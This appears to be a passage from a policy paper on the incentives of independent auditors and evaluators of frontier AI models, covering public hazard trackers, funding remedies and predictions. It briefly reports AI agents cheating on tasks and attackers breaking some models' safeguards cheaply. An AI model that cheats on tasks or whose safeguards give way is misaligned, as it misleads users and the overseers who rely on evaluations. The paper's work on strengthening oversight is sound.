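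A report without a pass or fail verdict can still mislead through its choice of questions or the wording of its summary. Unsettled science makes this harder to detect, because an evaluator can defend almost any judgement as reasonable. Cotra's proposal would make it easier for outsiders to recognise overly friendly evaluators. Its main weakness is that companies control much of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

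### Uninvited tests as unsolicited ratings

Anyone with access to a public model can test it without an invitation, much as a rating agency can issue an unsolicited rating. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It contains 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, which measure hazards such as help with chemical weapons and cheating by AI agents. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)). The research organisation FAR.AI had published a ranking of four models' safeguards in July. Two withstood attack, while attackers could break each of the others for less than $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

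These tests can discipline companies because the companies do not own the results. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, so a developer cannot hide a bad score. But its chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models and its cheating benchmark covers only 20, so a missing score does not show that a model did badly.

Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. In the main simulation by Dave and colleagues, private questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

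A startup that ranked models and sold protection against attacks could also be suspected of retaliation, because it could use a low score as a sales pitch. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but the best check would be to compare its scores for clients and non-clients with other testers' scores.

Companies have some power over uninvited testers too. Brundage and colleagues point out that some security research requires breaking a company's terms of use, and recommend legal protection for researchers who do this in good faith.

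Uninvited testers cannot examine a company's unreleased models, its training methods or the logs of a security incident. They also cannot measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because companies may use models internally with weaker protections. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not deployed internal safeguards. A good score for the public version of a model could therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous the version that staff use is.

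### Remedies and what each one changes

Appendix G of *Frontier AI Auditing* lists alternatives to payment by the audited company, including insurers, business customers, industry levies and funds run by regulators. Brundage and colleagues favour further study of insurers and regulators but recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

The table compares remedies in a market of five equal companies. If the evaluator lost a company, half of the loss would be income and half would be access.

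| Remedy | What it changes | Chance of detection that honesty requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20% |
| An independent fund selects and pays evaluators | The company no longer controls the income | 10% |
| An insurer or regulator that wants accuracy pays | The company no longer controls the income | 10% |
| The law guarantees this evaluator's access | The company no longer controls access | 10% |
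| A third party assigns and pays the evaluator, with guaranteed access | The company controls neither | 0%, but bribes and careless work remain possible |
| A register lists every test | Users can see that a result is missing | 20%, but detection becomes more likely |
| Expected damages equal 5% of the evaluator's future value | A false report costs more | 15% |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at the time. If the companies gained influence over the fund, the evaluator would depend on one funder instead of five. An evaluator that offended the fund could then lose all its income as well as one company's access,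 and it would report honestly only if a false report had at least a 60% chance of being detected.

Insurers might pay for too few audits because other people receive much of the benefit of knowing which providers are competent. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) finds this in a model of insurance for AI services that keep skilled people ready to take over when the AI fails. Raising liability limits does not help the market identify competent providers if insurers do not audit them.

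A government that pays evaluators has to choose what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies that face a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing for its effort. Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed something. Suppose the payment is 2 and good work costs 1. A careless regulator saves 1 but risks losing 2, so good work is more profitable only if the government would discover more than half of such failures. This remedy therefore needs a government that can check the regulators' work.

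*Audit the Auditors* (2026) supports announcing these checks in advance. In its model, auditors work harder when they expect more verification, and the person relying on the audit can make full use of this effect by committing to a fixed level of verification. Brundage and colleagues propose a public-interest body that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

A register, combined with a legal duty to be tested, would deal directly with unpublished tests like Meta's.

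Existing rules on access leave companies with much of the control. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice tells developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. Signing the code is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed. A right to access also does little for a strict evaluator if the company can appoint a more lenient one. The Illinois law requires audits but has developers commission them, so on its own it leaves them that choice. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also includes audits by "independent verification organizations".

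A law can also require audits that are too narrow to matter. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which seems to have done little to change employers' behaviour.

Liability works best when users can quickly show that a report was wrong. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) models auditors who check add-ons for language models and forfeit a deposit for a false verdict. They stay honest because the deposit is larger than any bribe a rational developer would pay. The scheme judges verdicts by whether auditors agree, a test that is much harder to apply to a forecast of a new model's dangers. A non-profit with few assets might also be unable to pay large damages, or might stop evaluating the riskiest models.

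Formal models of AI auditing can also assume away the access problem. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor decides how intensively to check whether a company has removed people's data from an AI model. The paper assumes the auditor already knows the AI model's relevant features, but in practice the company may control that information.

### Predictions that observers could check

With so few companies and evaluators, reliable tests of the theory may take years. These tests will also require evaluators to disclose who gave them access, when that access ended and who paid them.

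1. Evaluators that depend on a company's access should report milder findings about its released models than uninvited testers who study the same risks. The gap should be widest for the companies that matter most to the evaluator. If there is no gap, double reputation is probably a poor model of this market.
2. Companies should renew access less often after damaging reports than after mild ones. Equal renewal rates would undermine the main premise of the n-client illustration.
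3. After the Illinois audits begin in 2028, developers should be more likely to change auditors after a critical summary, and the new auditors should have milder records.
4. If a company starts buying services from a tester that ranks its models, its scores from that tester should rise relative to its scores elsewhere. A similar rise in all testers' scores would suggest that the models had become safer.
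5. Evaluators' mistakes should be most common just before legal deadlines and after experienced staff leave. If the errors come from overwork, they should include false alarms as well as missed dangers, whereas deliberate leniency should produce mainly missed dangers.
6. An evaluator that alone misses a serious danger should lose more work than one of several that miss it together, because companies can then turn to rivals with better records.
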